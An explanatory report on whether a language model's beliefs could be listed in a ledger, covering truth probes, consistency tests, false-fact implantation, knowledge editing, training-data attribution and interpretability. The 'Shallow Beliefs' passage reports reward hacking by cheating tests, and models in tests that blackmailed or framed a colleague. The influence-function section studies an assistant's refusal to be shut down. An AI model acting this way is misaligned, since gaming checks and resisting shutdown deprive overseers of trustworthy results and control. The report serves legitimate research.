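To be listed, the beliefs stored in a language model's weights must stay the same from one question to the next. Some do, mostly those about simple and familiar facts. Other apparent beliefs change with the wording of the question, irrelevant text nearby or what the user seems to want, so listing them as plain claims would misdescribe the model.

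### What should count as a belief

A system can store information without believing it. *Are language models rational?* (2024), a philosophical paper, points out that minds that have beliefs also have other states that represent the world. A model writing a story about a clinic that opens at midnight has to represent the clinic's opening time, but it need not treat that time as true outside the story.

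*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four standards for judging whether an internal state is a belief. A state can meet each standard to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: on subjects where the model should know the answer, the state should mostly match the truth, because true beliefs are supposed to explain why the model performs well.
- Coherence: the states should roughly obey logic and the laws of probability, and a rewording that keeps the meaning should not change them.
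- Uniformity: one method of reading the state should work for cities, numbers and job applicants alike.
- Use: the model should rely on the state when it works out what to write.

None of these is enough alone. Any set of clear, settled facts will also share properties other than truth, such as "most Westerners believe it" or "it is easy to check online", so an accurate reading might be detecting one of those instead. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier examined a method that was over 80% accurate on simple statements. When they added negated statements, such as "Paris is not the capital of France", accuracy fell to between 40% and 60%. Coherence doesn't show that a reading tracks truth either, since the opinions of most Westerners may be about as consistent as the truth is.

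Use matters most for a ledger, because it has to list the beliefs that the model uses to produce its answers. Researchers test for use by altering the model's internal state and checking how its output changes. In Herrmann and Levinstein's illustration, someone shifts a model's representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false, then asks the model what to take out in the rain. If the model now recommends a newspaper instead of an umbrella, it was using the belief.

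An older set of tests looks only at behaviour. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?*, 2021) reasoned that a model that accepts "a viper is a vertebrate" should also accept "vipers are vertebrates" and "a viper has a brain". Changing the first belief should not change the model's view of whether vipers are venomous. Their models had about 100 million parameters, which is tiny by today's standards, and gave matching answers to paraphrases less than 70% of the time. Changing one belief at a time also revealed many nonsensical links between beliefs, and a few beliefs affected a large fraction of all the others.

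### The model or the speaker?

Some critics think the search for beliefs is misguided because a model only produces what some speaker would say next, and any belief belongs to that speaker. For example, if a prompt begins with a page from a 1950 town guide, a good model will continue with 1950 opening hours. Herrmann and Levinstein quote a version of this argument by Shanahan, who wrote of a bare language model that "all it does, at a fundamental level, is sequence prediction".

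They reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, and people came to track the truth about many things as a by-product. A model trained to predict text may likewise track the truth because doing so helps it predict. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows one way this can happen. In the paper's training data, true statements tend to appear alongside other true ones, and false alongside false, so a model that registers whether a passage has been accurate so far can predict the rest better. A very small model trained on such data first memorised individual facts and later, over a longer period, learned to separate true statements from false ones.

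The reply shows that a model could have beliefs of its own, but the critics are right that much of its output may follow a speaker's opinions instead. The same training pressure also rewards a model for noticing that a speaker is unreliable and continuing the text with falsehoods. To tell whether a given reading reflects the model's own belief or the speaker's opinion, researchers need cases where the speaker is wrong.

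### Reading truth from activations

A truth probe is a probe that tries to read from a model's activations whether the model represents a statement as true. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, build one as follows:

1. Give the model many statements already known to be true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. Record the activations at one layer when the model reaches the final full stop. For Llama 3.1 8B, this is a list $h$ of 4,096 numbers. Subtract the average list, $\mu$.
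3. Find the list of weights $w$ that best separates the true statements from the false ones. The probe's reading is

$$p(\text{true}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot (h - \mu)}}$$

4. Test the probe on statements it has not seen, and then on other topics.

The probe's weights $w$ define a direction in activation space, which researchers call a truth direction. The usual score, AUROC, is the probability that the probe ranks a random true statement above a random false one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a score of 0 means the probe ranks every false statement above every true one.

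Some probes trained on one topic work well on another. A probe that Poulis and colleagues trained on sums such as "37 + 15 = 52" scored 0.96 on average on statements about cities. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares earlier probes by Marks and Tegmark with a program that uses only the wording. After training on comparisons of numbers, the program classified 49% of Spanish–English translations correctly and the probes classified 97% correctly, so the probes had picked up something beyond the choice of words. But probes trained only on "larger than" statements did badly on "smaller than" statements, classifying 7% correctly in a model with 13 billion parameters and 55% in one with 70 billion.

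A probe's results depend heavily on the layer it reads, the wording of the prompt and the statements it was trained on. In the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Poulis and colleagues found that a probe trained on statements about cities classified almost all new ones correctly but almost all negated ones incorrectly. By the middle layers, it classified both kinds well. Placing the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement made the truth direction almost perpendicular to the one found without the question. A probe trained on statements counting how many of two listed cities are in a country scored only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while one trained on the five-city lists scored 0.82. The largest model tested had 9 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

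A probe that fails on new wording may just be a bad probe. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, ruled this out by training a new probe for every change of wording. They added typing errors, translated the statements or put them in the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*. On simple statements in their original wording, the probes scored at least 0.96. The scores fell as the text became less like ordinary writing, and on exam questions they fell even where the model had answered the original correctly. The model can evidently answer a question correctly and still lack a clear internal signal of whether an oddly worded version of the answer is true.

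Nearby text can also shift a probe's reading. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested pairs of sentences about a picture, such as "Four children are playing in some water" followed by "The children are wet". The first sentence should make the second more likely, and random characters in its place should have no effect. Yet when probes were trained on statements without context, random characters or an unrelated sentence often moved the reading about as much as the relevant sentence did. Training the probes on statements in context reduced these false effects to between 0.4 and 0.8 of the real one. The models tested were from the Llama 2 generation, which is now old.

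*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested cases where the truth differs from what the speaker would say. Its probes for Llama 3.3 70B transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. But they could barely distinguish honest answers to science questions from answers the model had changed after a user who claimed expertise suggested a different one, with scores of about 0.55. In another test, the prompt told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, and the researchers counted true statements as lies because they broke the role. A probe that tracked factual truth should then score near 0, and one that tracked conformity to the role should score near 1. The probes again scored about 0.55, so they did not reliably track either.

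A probe trained on all of these cases together did well on every one, which suggests that the model has a general truth direction. But pushing the activations along the most general direction made the model's answers slightly worse, while pushing along a direction specific to one subject made it more confident of correct answers. The most uniform direction may therefore fail the standard of use. Schouten and colleagues found some evidence that models do use a truth direction. When they pushed a premise towards falsehood, the reading for conclusions that follow from it fell by up to ten percentage points. However, they measured the conclusions with the same probe and did not check the model's own answers.

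### Asking the same thing in different ways

A simpler approach is to ask the model questions and compare its answers. For *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models*, Gu and Chen (2026) wrote 350 logic questions and four variants of each, using passive wording, negation, double negation and contrapositives. The contrapositive of "if it is raining, the ground is wet" is "if the ground is not wet, it is not raining". They ran the tests in April 2026.

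| Model | Original question right | All five versions right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 98.9% | 60.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, high reasoning effort | 96.0% | 85.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.9% | 86.6% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 92.9% | 86.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.1% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.9% | 89.4% |
| o4-mini | 98.6% | 96.9% |

Part of the drop is expected, because a model that got each version right 98.9% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right $0.989^5 \approx 94.6\%$ of the time. The fall to 60.3% is much larger and comes mostly from particular kinds of rewording. GPT-5.4-mini remained consistent for 98.7% of questions under passive wording, but for only 72.4% under contrapositives.

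Failures of this kind do not always mean that the belief is unstable. One set of questions asks about facts, such as that cats are mammals, using two or three stacked negations. GPT-5.4 answered every version correctly for only half of this set, but for 94% when it reasoned at high effort. The model seems more likely to have misread the questions than to have changed its beliefs. Small differences in wording can have the same effect. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports very different accuracy when the same negation appears as a prefix, as in "unlikely", or as the word "not". More reasoning can also make answers worse. At high effort, GPT-5.4 wrongly answered "Cannot be determined" to 119 of the 250 questions about "all" and "some".

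Degrees of belief allow a finer test. Suppose a model thinks there is an 80% chance that a website is careful. It gives the clinic a 90% chance of opening on Monday if the site is careful and 40% if it is careless. It is then committed to

$$0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$$

A model's answers conflict if it gives a probability of 70% when asked directly but its other answers imply a different number. In *Latent Coherence*, Potash (2026) tested seven recent models for such conflicts, asking for each number in a separate conversation. The direct answer differed from the one calculated from the other answers by an average of 1.5 percentage points for GPT-6.1 Sol and 1.9 for Claude Opus 5.5. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, had an average gap equivalent to about nine points for a probability near 50%.

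Potash also repeated some questions in three wordings, to separate random variation from lasting conflict. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash had equal average gaps, but GLM's mostly scattered around zero as the wording changed, while Gemini's tended to persist. A ledger could list the average of GLM's answers. For Gemini, it would often need two degrees of belief in the same claim, depending on the route to the answer. In every model, larger gaps went with larger errors, so the gaps could help flag doubtful entries even when the correct answers are unknown. However, the prompts supply all the evidence, so these questions test what models infer more than what they have stored.

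Measurements of a model's degree of belief also depend on the method used. A claim and its negation should have probabilities that add up to 1. According to *Beyond Calibration* (2026), Qwen3.8-27B missed this by 0.293 when researchers took the probability from the first word of its answer, and by 0.122 when it wrote the probability as a number. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) used a probe to read how far models believed one claim given another, and at most 0.206% of pairs met all its conditions for coherence. A pair failed if it missed any condition by more than one part in a hundred million, so the figure doesn't show how large the conflicts were.

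Incoherence does not rule out belief in a language model, just as it does not for the author in the preface paradox. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) also makes this point. Training may also fix the incoherence, since *Revealed Rationality* (2026) lists several studies in which it made models' probabilities more coherent.

### Implanting a false fact

A model's natural beliefs are hard to study because nobody knows exactly what in its training produced them. Researchers can avoid this problem by giving a model a false belief and observing how it behaves. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used a method called synthetic document finetuning. To make a model believe that cakes bake at 450°F (the usual temperature is 350°F), they wrote a detailed description of a world where this is true. Another model turned the description into 40,000 varied documents,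 such as news articles and textbook pages. The researchers mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and trained Llama 3.3 70B on the result. They repeated this for 24 false facts, one at a time.

The models usually applied the false beliefs to related tasks. For example, they used the false temperature when they wrote code for a smart oven, described safety rules for bakery kitchens or estimated a bakery's maintenance budget. Most of the beliefs also persisted when the researchers told the models that their training had included something false and that they should answer from common sense, and when a second model argued against the belief for four turns. In a test on Qwen3-32B, up to 1,200 tokens of critical reasoning made almost no difference.

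How deeply an implanted fact took hold depended on how plausible it was. Ordinary truth probes classed most implanted claims as true and the facts they replaced as false. The researchers then trained stricter probes on a smaller model to look for any direction that separated implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

| Kind of false fact | Example | Could the stricter probes detect it? |
|---|---|---|
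| Event after the training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | No |
| Event within the period of the training data | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Not in three of five cases |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Yes |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Yes |

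Detecting an implanted fact with a probe does not prove that the model disbelieves it, because the probe may have picked up a quirk of the synthetic documents, which contain unusually many words expressing surprise. One part of the probe responded to hypothetical scenarios, so the model may represent some implanted facts more like suppositions than beliefs.

The gravity model's beliefs would be especially hard to list. It used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems, but when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly called the law false. Its solutions alone would justify recording that it believes the law, while its answer about the text would justify recording that it believes the law is false.

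An implanted belief can pass the behavioural tests without replacing what was there before. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) studied reward hacking, in which a model passes a test by cheating, for example by ending a program before the checks run. Models that learn to cheat often misbehave more widely, and in the tests some blackmailed or framed a colleague. A prompt saying that the cheating is acceptable prevents this wider misbehaviour. Jose and Stastny tried to get the same protection from about 56,000 synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. Afterwards the model endorsed this view, defended it in debate and approved of its own cheating.

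When they trained the model on coding problems that rewarded cheating, its misbehaviour still spread. Its misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models trained without the documents. The model had apparently kept its old association between cheating and bad character despite its new opinion. Documents that created a new association, between reward hacking and judging actions by their consequences, did carry over into later training. The experiment used only one model and one training environment, and a value judgement may be harder to implant than a baking temperature. But the experiment shows that a model's answers can pass a wide range of tests while older associations still shape how it learns.

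### Editing the weights directly

Knowledge editing is a quicker way to change a belief. Researchers locate the parts of a model associated with a fact and adjust the weights there, so that the phrase "the optimal temperature for baking a cake" leads to 450°F instead of 350°F. Slocum and colleagues compared their documents with AlphaEdit, one of the best knowledge editing methods. For AlphaEdit, they split each false story into single-sentence claims and entered each claim as a separate edit.

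The edits often established one aspect or consequence of the story without producing a coherent belief. A model might give the new temperature when asked and still write oven code for the old one. Models also abandoned the edited beliefs when challenged. With the false fact in the prompt instead, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it in debate.

Hase and colleagues found that the performance of early editing methods also dropped sharply when they were used to change several beliefs in a row. Unlike a truth maintenance system, a language model has no separate record of the link between a baking temperature and an oven program that an editor could follow. Training on thousands of varied documents seems to work better because the documents cover many of the consequences of the changed belief.

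### Which beliefs could be listed?

Simple, familiar facts are the best candidates for listing. Large models usually give the same answer when a question about such a fact is reworded in ordinary ways, and probes separate the true statements from the false ones well. Results with implanted facts suggest that a plausible detail learned from enough varied text can be just as stable, even if it is false. A ledger could list beliefs of both kinds once each has been checked with a direct question, a task that depends on the answer, and a challenge to the answer.

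A conclusion that the model works out again each time is a poorer candidate for listing as a belief. If the model has to count cities or combine several uncertain reports, its answer may depend on how the question is worded and how much the model reasons. The ledger should then record the calculation and its inputs, as a truth maintenance system does, rather than treat the latest answer as a stored belief.

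Claims that the model asserts in one setting and rejects in another are the least suitable for listing. Examples are the inverse cube law and an answer that the model drops when an expert disagrees. To be accurate, an entry for such a claim would have to include the setting, as in "uses the inverse cube law in physics problems, rejects it when checking a text". An operator could not treat that entry as a single belief to correct or withdraw.

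Even for the most stable belief, these tests provide only part of a list entry. They can show that a model believes cakes bake at 350°F and uses this in a recipe, but not where the belief came from.

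## Can a belief be traced to the text that taught it?

Researchers can predict very accurately how removing training data would change a particular answer, but so far only for small models or short training runs, and each prediction takes several times as much computation as the training itself. The methods that work on large models take less computation, but they find texts that slightly raised the probability of an answer or that contain the same words, and the belief may not have come from those texts.

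### Training without the document

The most direct way to test whether a document taught a model something is to retrain the model without it. If the original model believed that a clinic opens on Monday and the retrained one doesn't, the original needed that document to learn it. But each test takes a whole training run, and a large model's training text can contain billions of documents.

An influence function estimates the result without retraining. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. It estimates how an answer would change if one document counted for slightly more or slightly less in training. Suppose there are $N$ training passages, and passage $x_m$ gets a small extra weight $\varepsilon$. Training then looks for the model weights

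$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \arg\min_{\theta} \left[ \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell(x_i; \theta) + \varepsilon\, \ell(x_m; \theta) \right]$$

where $\ell$ is the model's error on a passage, as before. Let $f(\theta)$ be the quantity of interest, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to "Monday". The influence of the passage is the rate at which $f$ changes as $\varepsilon$ grows from zero:

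$$\text{influence}(x_m) = -\nabla f(\theta)^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla \ell(x_m; \theta)$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left.

- $\nabla \ell(x_m; \theta)$ is the gradient of the error on the passage. With the minus sign, it gives the push that the passage exerts on the weights.
- $H$, the Hessian, describes the curvature of the average error over all passages. Its inverse turns the push into a movement. The weights move a long way in directions where the average error is nearly flat, and hardly at all where it rises steeply.
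- $\nabla f(\theta)$ measures how much the answer changes when each weight moves.

Setting $\varepsilon = -1/N$ removes the passage, so the predicted effect of removing it is its influence times $-1/N$.

A model with a single weight shows how accurate the estimate can be. Let each passage be a number $x$, with error $\frac{1}{2}(\theta - x)^2$. Training then sets $\theta$ to the average of the numbers. Suppose there are 1,000 numbers, their average is 5 and one of them is 9. The gradient for that number is $5 - 9 = -4$, the curvature is 1, and if $f$ is the weight itself, the influence is 4. The formula predicts that removing the number will lower the weight by $4/1000 = 0.004$. The true change is $4/999$, or about 0.004004. With only three numbers and the same average, the formula would predict a fall of 1.33, but the true fall would be 2, because removing a third of the data is not a small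 change.

The calculation is much harder for a language model, because $H$ has a row and a column for every weight. With a billion weights, it has $10^{18}$ entries. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest model analysed this way before had 300 million. They treated each layer as independent of the others and replaced its part of $H$ with a combination of two much smaller tables. For a layer with 10,000 inputs and 10,000 outputs, that means about 200 million entries instead of $10^{16}$. They calculated the product of $\nabla f(\theta)^{\top}$ and the inverse once per question, then multiplied it by the gradient of each training passage. They also used a keyword filter to choose some of the passages and reused each passage's gradient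 for dozens of questions. Even so, they could search only a fraction of the training text and probably missed some passages with more influence than those they found.

The formula also assumes that training has reached the lowest possible error, which is rarely true of a large model. If it hasn't, $H$ may have no usable inverse. Grosse and colleagues therefore used an approximation to $H$ with no negative curvature and added a small constant to its diagonal. With these changes, the score estimates the effect of giving a passage extra weight while keeping the model close to its present weights and outputs, which differs from the effect of retraining. They checked their estimates against this new target but did not test how well the target matches what happens in training.

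One question was which texts lay behind an AI assistant's refusal to be shut down. For a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the assistant's reply, such as "continue" and "existing", but little else. One was about Anglican churches in colonial America. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the most influential passage was a science-fiction scene in which a spaceship's computer pleads with its crew to stay. In general, the influence on an answer was spread over many passages.

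Surprisingly, a passage had much influence only if phrases related to the question came before phrases related to the answer. By that pattern, "Monday is the day the clinic opens" would have almost no influence on how a model completes "The clinic opens on", although a human reader would accept it as a source for the answer.

### How accurate are the estimates?

The usual test of a tracing method is to remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model, and see how its answer changes. Researchers repeat this many times with different parts removed, then calculate the rank correlation between the changes the method predicted and the actual changes, which is 1 for a perfect method.

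Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, came close to that. They went back through the training run step by step and calculated how each passage's weight affected every later step, so they didn't have to approximate $H$. They tested the method on fine-tuning, which is extra training on a smaller set of examples. When they removed 1% of the fine-tuning data for Gemma-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, their predictions scored 0.97, while earlier methods did no better than guessing. The accuracy fell when they removed more of the data, such as 20%.

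Tracing each answer takes three to five times as much compute as the training run. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, reduced this by tracing mixtures of questions and estimating the result for each question. For 500 questions to a model with 92 million parameters, the method scored 0.39 with 50 passes back through the training run and 0.55 with 100. The full method, with a pass for each question, scored 0.995.

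The method has been easier to scale up than to check. *LoRIF* (2026) stores compressed gradients and works on models as large as the 70-billion-parameter Apertus. But its large experiments trace answers to fine-tuning examples, and the paper leaves tests on a full pretraining corpus to future work.

A score for removing 1% of the data is also of little use for judging the effect of a single document. Two training runs on identical data usually produce slightly different models, because the starting weights and the order of the passages are random. In an experiment with a small network, *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compared models that had each trained without a different example. Their outputs varied so much from run to run that the effect of the missing example was visible only in averages over a very large number of runs. Ilyas and Engstrom avoid this problem by fixing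 every random choice, so that their predictions are about one particular model. Predictions used in a ledger have to be this specific, because its entries are about the beliefs of the system that keeps it.

### Influential texts that do not state the fact

Even an accurate influence score may not point to a document that anyone would call the source. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on English Wikipedia and tested it on 3,221 facts, such as that Warsaw is the capital of Poland. The two names in each fact appeared together at least ten times. A fact counted as learned only if the model ranked the right answer first under three different wordings. The model had learned 20.5% of the facts, or about 660.

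They then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both names in a learned fact. If one of the names was fairly rare, they also removed sentences that mentioned only that name. A new model trained on the remaining text no longer knew 261 of the facts, but it got some others right that the first model had missed, so overall accuracy fell by only 3.2 percentage points. The new model still knew about 400 of the facts, even though nearly all the text that could have stated them was gone. The search probably missed some sentences, for instance ones that used an unusual form of a name. A model can also get a fact right without having read it, if the answer is a common one or follows from related facts.

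The 261 lost facts make a good test because the removed text clearly mattered to them. Sindlinger and colleagues used three influence methods to rank the training sentences for each fact. With the best method, only 26% of the top ten sentences mentioned both names. With another method, the most consistent across all their experiments, 19% mentioned both names and 66% mentioned only one. Some were fragments, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Others stated the same relation for a different country.

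Some of these sentences may have contributed to the answer. If a model has to pick the capital of France from a list of cities, every mention of Paris in its training text makes it more likely to pick "Paris", whether or not the sentence says anything about capitals. Such a sentence helps cause the answer but isn't evidence for it. The "source" entry in a ledger would have to distinguish causes from evidence, because an auditor who opens the top-ranked document and finds a dateline from Buenos Aires learns nothing about whether the belief is well founded.

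Larger models seem to do somewhat better. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Ruis and colleagues on models with 7 and 35 billion parameters, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in 30% to 55% of cases. *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that the gap between influential passages and passages that state the fact narrows as models grow.

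### Searching for the same words

A simpler approach is to search the training text for the words of the answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) does this for OLMo, a family of language models from the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes all their training data. Most commercial developers keep theirs private, so outsiders can't run such a search. The largest OLMo model that OLMoTrace covers was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens, and a search takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical answer.

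The search is fast because the system has already indexed every position in the training text, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. To find the longest match for a stretch of the answer, it looks up where that stretch would fall in the order. If the exact words aren't there, the longest partial match is in one of the two neighbouring entries, because alphabetical order puts text with the same opening together. The system runs this search from every word of the answer at once. It keeps the matches that are longest and contain the rarest words, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by how many important words they share with the conversation.

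In one example, an OLMo model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair. The search found documents with the same words, and users could follow a link to the original web page to check the claim.

Liu and colleagues warn that a match should not be taken as a cause of the answer, or even as evidence for it. In the clinic example, a model may have learned the opening day from a table or a page in French, then happened to phrase it in the same words as some other page. The search would also return a page that said "It is a myth that the clinic opens on Monday", even though that page contradicts the belief.

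The search can also miss the true source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Each changed name interrupts the match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. For passages of more than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the original program much lower than a rival method did.

A ledger could still record that a statement's words appear in particular training documents. A person can verify this easily and with certainty, and can read the documents. Showing that the model learned the statement from those documents requires testing what changes when they are removed.

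### Ten documents, one fact

Removing documents one at a time has a serious flaw when several of them state the same fact. Suppose ten training documents say the clinic opens on Monday, and each one halves the model's remaining doubt. With $k$ documents, the model's confidence is $1 - 0.5^k$.

| Documents left in training | Confidence in "Monday" |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% |
| 9 | 99.8% |
| 5 | 96.9% |
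| 1 | 50.0% |
| 0 | 0% |

Removing any one of the ten documents lowers the confidence by 0.1 percentage points, so each gets a score close to zero. The ten scores add up to about one point, but removing all ten documents lowers the confidence by 99.9 points, because they are the whole source of the belief. A program that lists only high-scoring documents would list none of them.

Influence functions have the same flaw, since they usually score a group by adding up the scores of its members. *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (Heo, Yun and colleagues, 2026) adds a term for each pair of documents, which is large when both push the model in a similar direction. In tests on small networks, this predicted the effect of removing groups considerably better. But pair terms are not enough for the clinic, because most of the effect appears when the last few documents are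 removed. Removing two documents lowers the confidence by 0.3 points, which is 0.1 more than the sum of their separate effects. There are 45 pairs, so even with perfect pair terms the predicted fall is only about 5.4 points.

Another method, the Shapley value, comes from the theory of how to divide the gains from cooperation. It adds the documents in every possible order and averages how much each one raises the confidence when it is added. The ten documents are interchangeable, so each gets a tenth of the total, or about 10 points. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (Bai and Zhi, 2026) works out an extreme case in which one document from a group is enough. Removing the documents one at a time then gives each member a score of exactly zero, while the Shapley value gives each an equal share of the total.

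The Shapley values add up correctly but can mislead in the opposite way. A reader might take a score of 10 points to mean that deleting the document would noticeably weaken the belief, but the belief would hardly change. Bai and Zhi argue more generally that the value of a training example depends on which others are present, so no single number can express it. Calculating Shapley values exactly can also require a result for every subset of the documents, and ten documents have 1,024 subsets.

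A ledger should therefore record the group as a whole. In the notation of Green and colleagues, where plus means that either source is enough, the entry would be roughly

$$d_1 + d_2 + \dots + d_{10}$$

together with the measured effect of removing all ten and, if anyone has tested it, how many the model needs. "Enough" is a simplification here, since one document alone produces a confidence of only 50%.

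The entry should also record whether the documents are independent. If nine of them copied the day from the first, the ten count as only one piece of evidence, like the clinic's website and the directory that copied it. But all ten still helped cause the belief, because training on each one pushes the weights towards "Monday". If the day is wrong, an operator who wants to keep the mistake out of the next model has to delete all ten.

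Finding all ten texts is the hard part. A word search will find the close copies but miss the paraphrases, and influence scores may be too small to identify any of the ten. Some facts survived in Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment, which shows that even a thorough search can leave enough text behind for the model to reach the same answer.

### Teaching a model to name its source

All the methods so far work from outside the model. Another method is to label each training document and train the model to give the source document's label along with the answer. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, using invented facts about invented people so that the model could not have learned them already.

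1. They wrote 100,000 short documents, each with facts about two to four people, such as "Lora Johnston works at Microsoft Teams". Each fact appeared in only one document. The document's label consisted of the first three letters of each person's surname, for example "bro-goo-aus-joh".
2. They continued the training of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion parameters, on all the documents with their labels.
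3. They used half of the documents to teach the model to answer a question and then give the label.
4. They asked about facts from the other half, which the model had read with labels but had never practised citing.

When the label came after every sentence in training, the model answered 88.8% of these questions correctly. For 47.3% of the correct answers, its first choice of label was also right. With random eight-digit labels, that share was 39.8%, so the letters helped somewhat, but the model was not just guessing from surnames. When two questions were about people with the same surname, its top ten labels for one also hardly overlapped with those for the other.

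Putting the label only once, at the beginning or end of a document, mostly failed. The model seemed to connect the label with the document as a whole rather than with each fact. A label at the end worked reasonably well if the model first recited the rest of the document and then gave the label. The model also needed to see each document several times, with its sentences in a different order each time. Repeating the labels made the training text about 80% longer and made the model worse at predicting ordinary text.

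These results show that a model can store the source of a fact alongside the fact, which ordinary training does not require. They do not show that it would name the right source in ordinary text. Each invented fact appeared in only one document, so a correct label always named the document that taught it. If ten documents state a fact, the model could learn it from all of them and give the label of any one. Facts the model learned before the labelled training have no label, so any label it gives for them can only name a document it was trained on later.

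Khalifa and colleagues suggest saving effort by labelling only reliable sources, such as Wikipedia. But a model that picked up a belief from an unlabelled forum post and was later trained on a similar Wikipedia article could then misleadingly cite Wikipedia as the source. In their tests, the software also restricted the model to labels that existed, so a wrong citation looked as genuine as a right one.

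### From memory or from the page?

When an assistant looks up the clinic's website before it answers, the website is another possible source of the answer. If the page says Monday and the model had already learned Monday in training, a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether it came from the page or from training. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, looked for a difference in the model's activations between the two cases.

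They ran each model twice on the same task, once with a document in the prompt and once without. At selected layers, they took the difference between the two runs' activations at the last word position and reduced it to a single number per layer. From these numbers and some comparisons of the two outputs, a simple classifier predicted whether the document had been in the model's training data. The documents were 250 Wikipedia passages of 128 tokens. Half dated from before March 2017, and the models had probably seen them in training. The other half dated from after February 2018 and served as the unseen documents.

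The classifier scored between 0.71 and 0.95 on nine models, on the same scale as the truth probes, where guessing gives 0.5. Methods based on the probability the model assigned to the text scored only 0.55 to 0.60. Leaving out the comparisons of the outputs changed the classifier's average score by less than 0.01, so almost all of the signal came from the activations. The method scored 0.84 to 0.97 on passages from books, but did no better than chance on MIMIR, another set of Wikipedia passages.

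Yu and colleagues attribute the failure on MIMIR to how that set was built. A less favourable explanation is also possible. All the unseen passages in the main test were newer, so the classifier may have detected signs of a later date rather than a trace of training. Scores mostly held up in a control with passages on similar topics, but matching topics does not rule out an effect of date.

Even if the classifier does detect training exposure, it can't show for certain where any one answer came from, as Yu and colleagues acknowledge. A model may have seen a document in training and still read the answer from the copy in the prompt, and a new document may resemble one from training closely enough for the model to answer from memory. Their method detects an average difference between two groups of documents. They write that identifying the source of a particular answer would first require experiments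 that force the model to use one source or the other.

The test proposed for an attached ledger, changing or removing the entry, helps only partly here. Changing the page from Monday to Tuesday creates a conflict between the page and the model's memory, and the model might follow the page only when the two differ and otherwise answer from memory. Suppose the model answers Tuesday when the page says Tuesday, but still answers Monday when there is no page. The ledger can then accurately record only that the page and the training could each have produced the original answer, and that nobody knows which did.

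## What can interpretability tools reveal about a model's reasons?

Interpretability tools can sometimes identify the internal steps that led a model to an answer, and researchers can check a step by altering it and seeing whether the answer changes. A confirmed step is the closest thing a language model has to a record of what supports a belief. But the tools miss much of the computation, and one of them produces fluent descriptions with many false details. They also examine the model while it processes one text, so they show little about what it believes the rest of the time.

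Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, developed three of the most informative tools, largely on their own models. All three use the model's activations and do not rely on its own account of its reasons.

### A graph of one answer

The individual units of a language model are hard to interpret, because one unit often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activity that each respond to something recognisable, such as mentions of Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to draw attribution graphs, which map the steps from the words of a prompt to the model's next word. They built the graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku as follows:

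1. They trained a second network to imitate the model's MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process one word position at a time. It had 30 million features, and the training pushed it to use only a few of them at once.
2. For each prompt, they put this network in place of the MLP blocks. They kept the model's attention, which moves information between word positions, exactly as it was in the original run, and added a correction for whatever the network got wrong. The combination gives the same output as the original model.
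3. With these parts fixed, the effect of one feature on a later one is a simple multiplication. If feature $s$ has activity $a_s$ and its connection to feature $t$ has weight $w_{s \to t}$, the arrow from $s$ to $t$ has strength $a_s \, w_{s \to t}$.
4. They removed the features and arrows that mattered least for the answer and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

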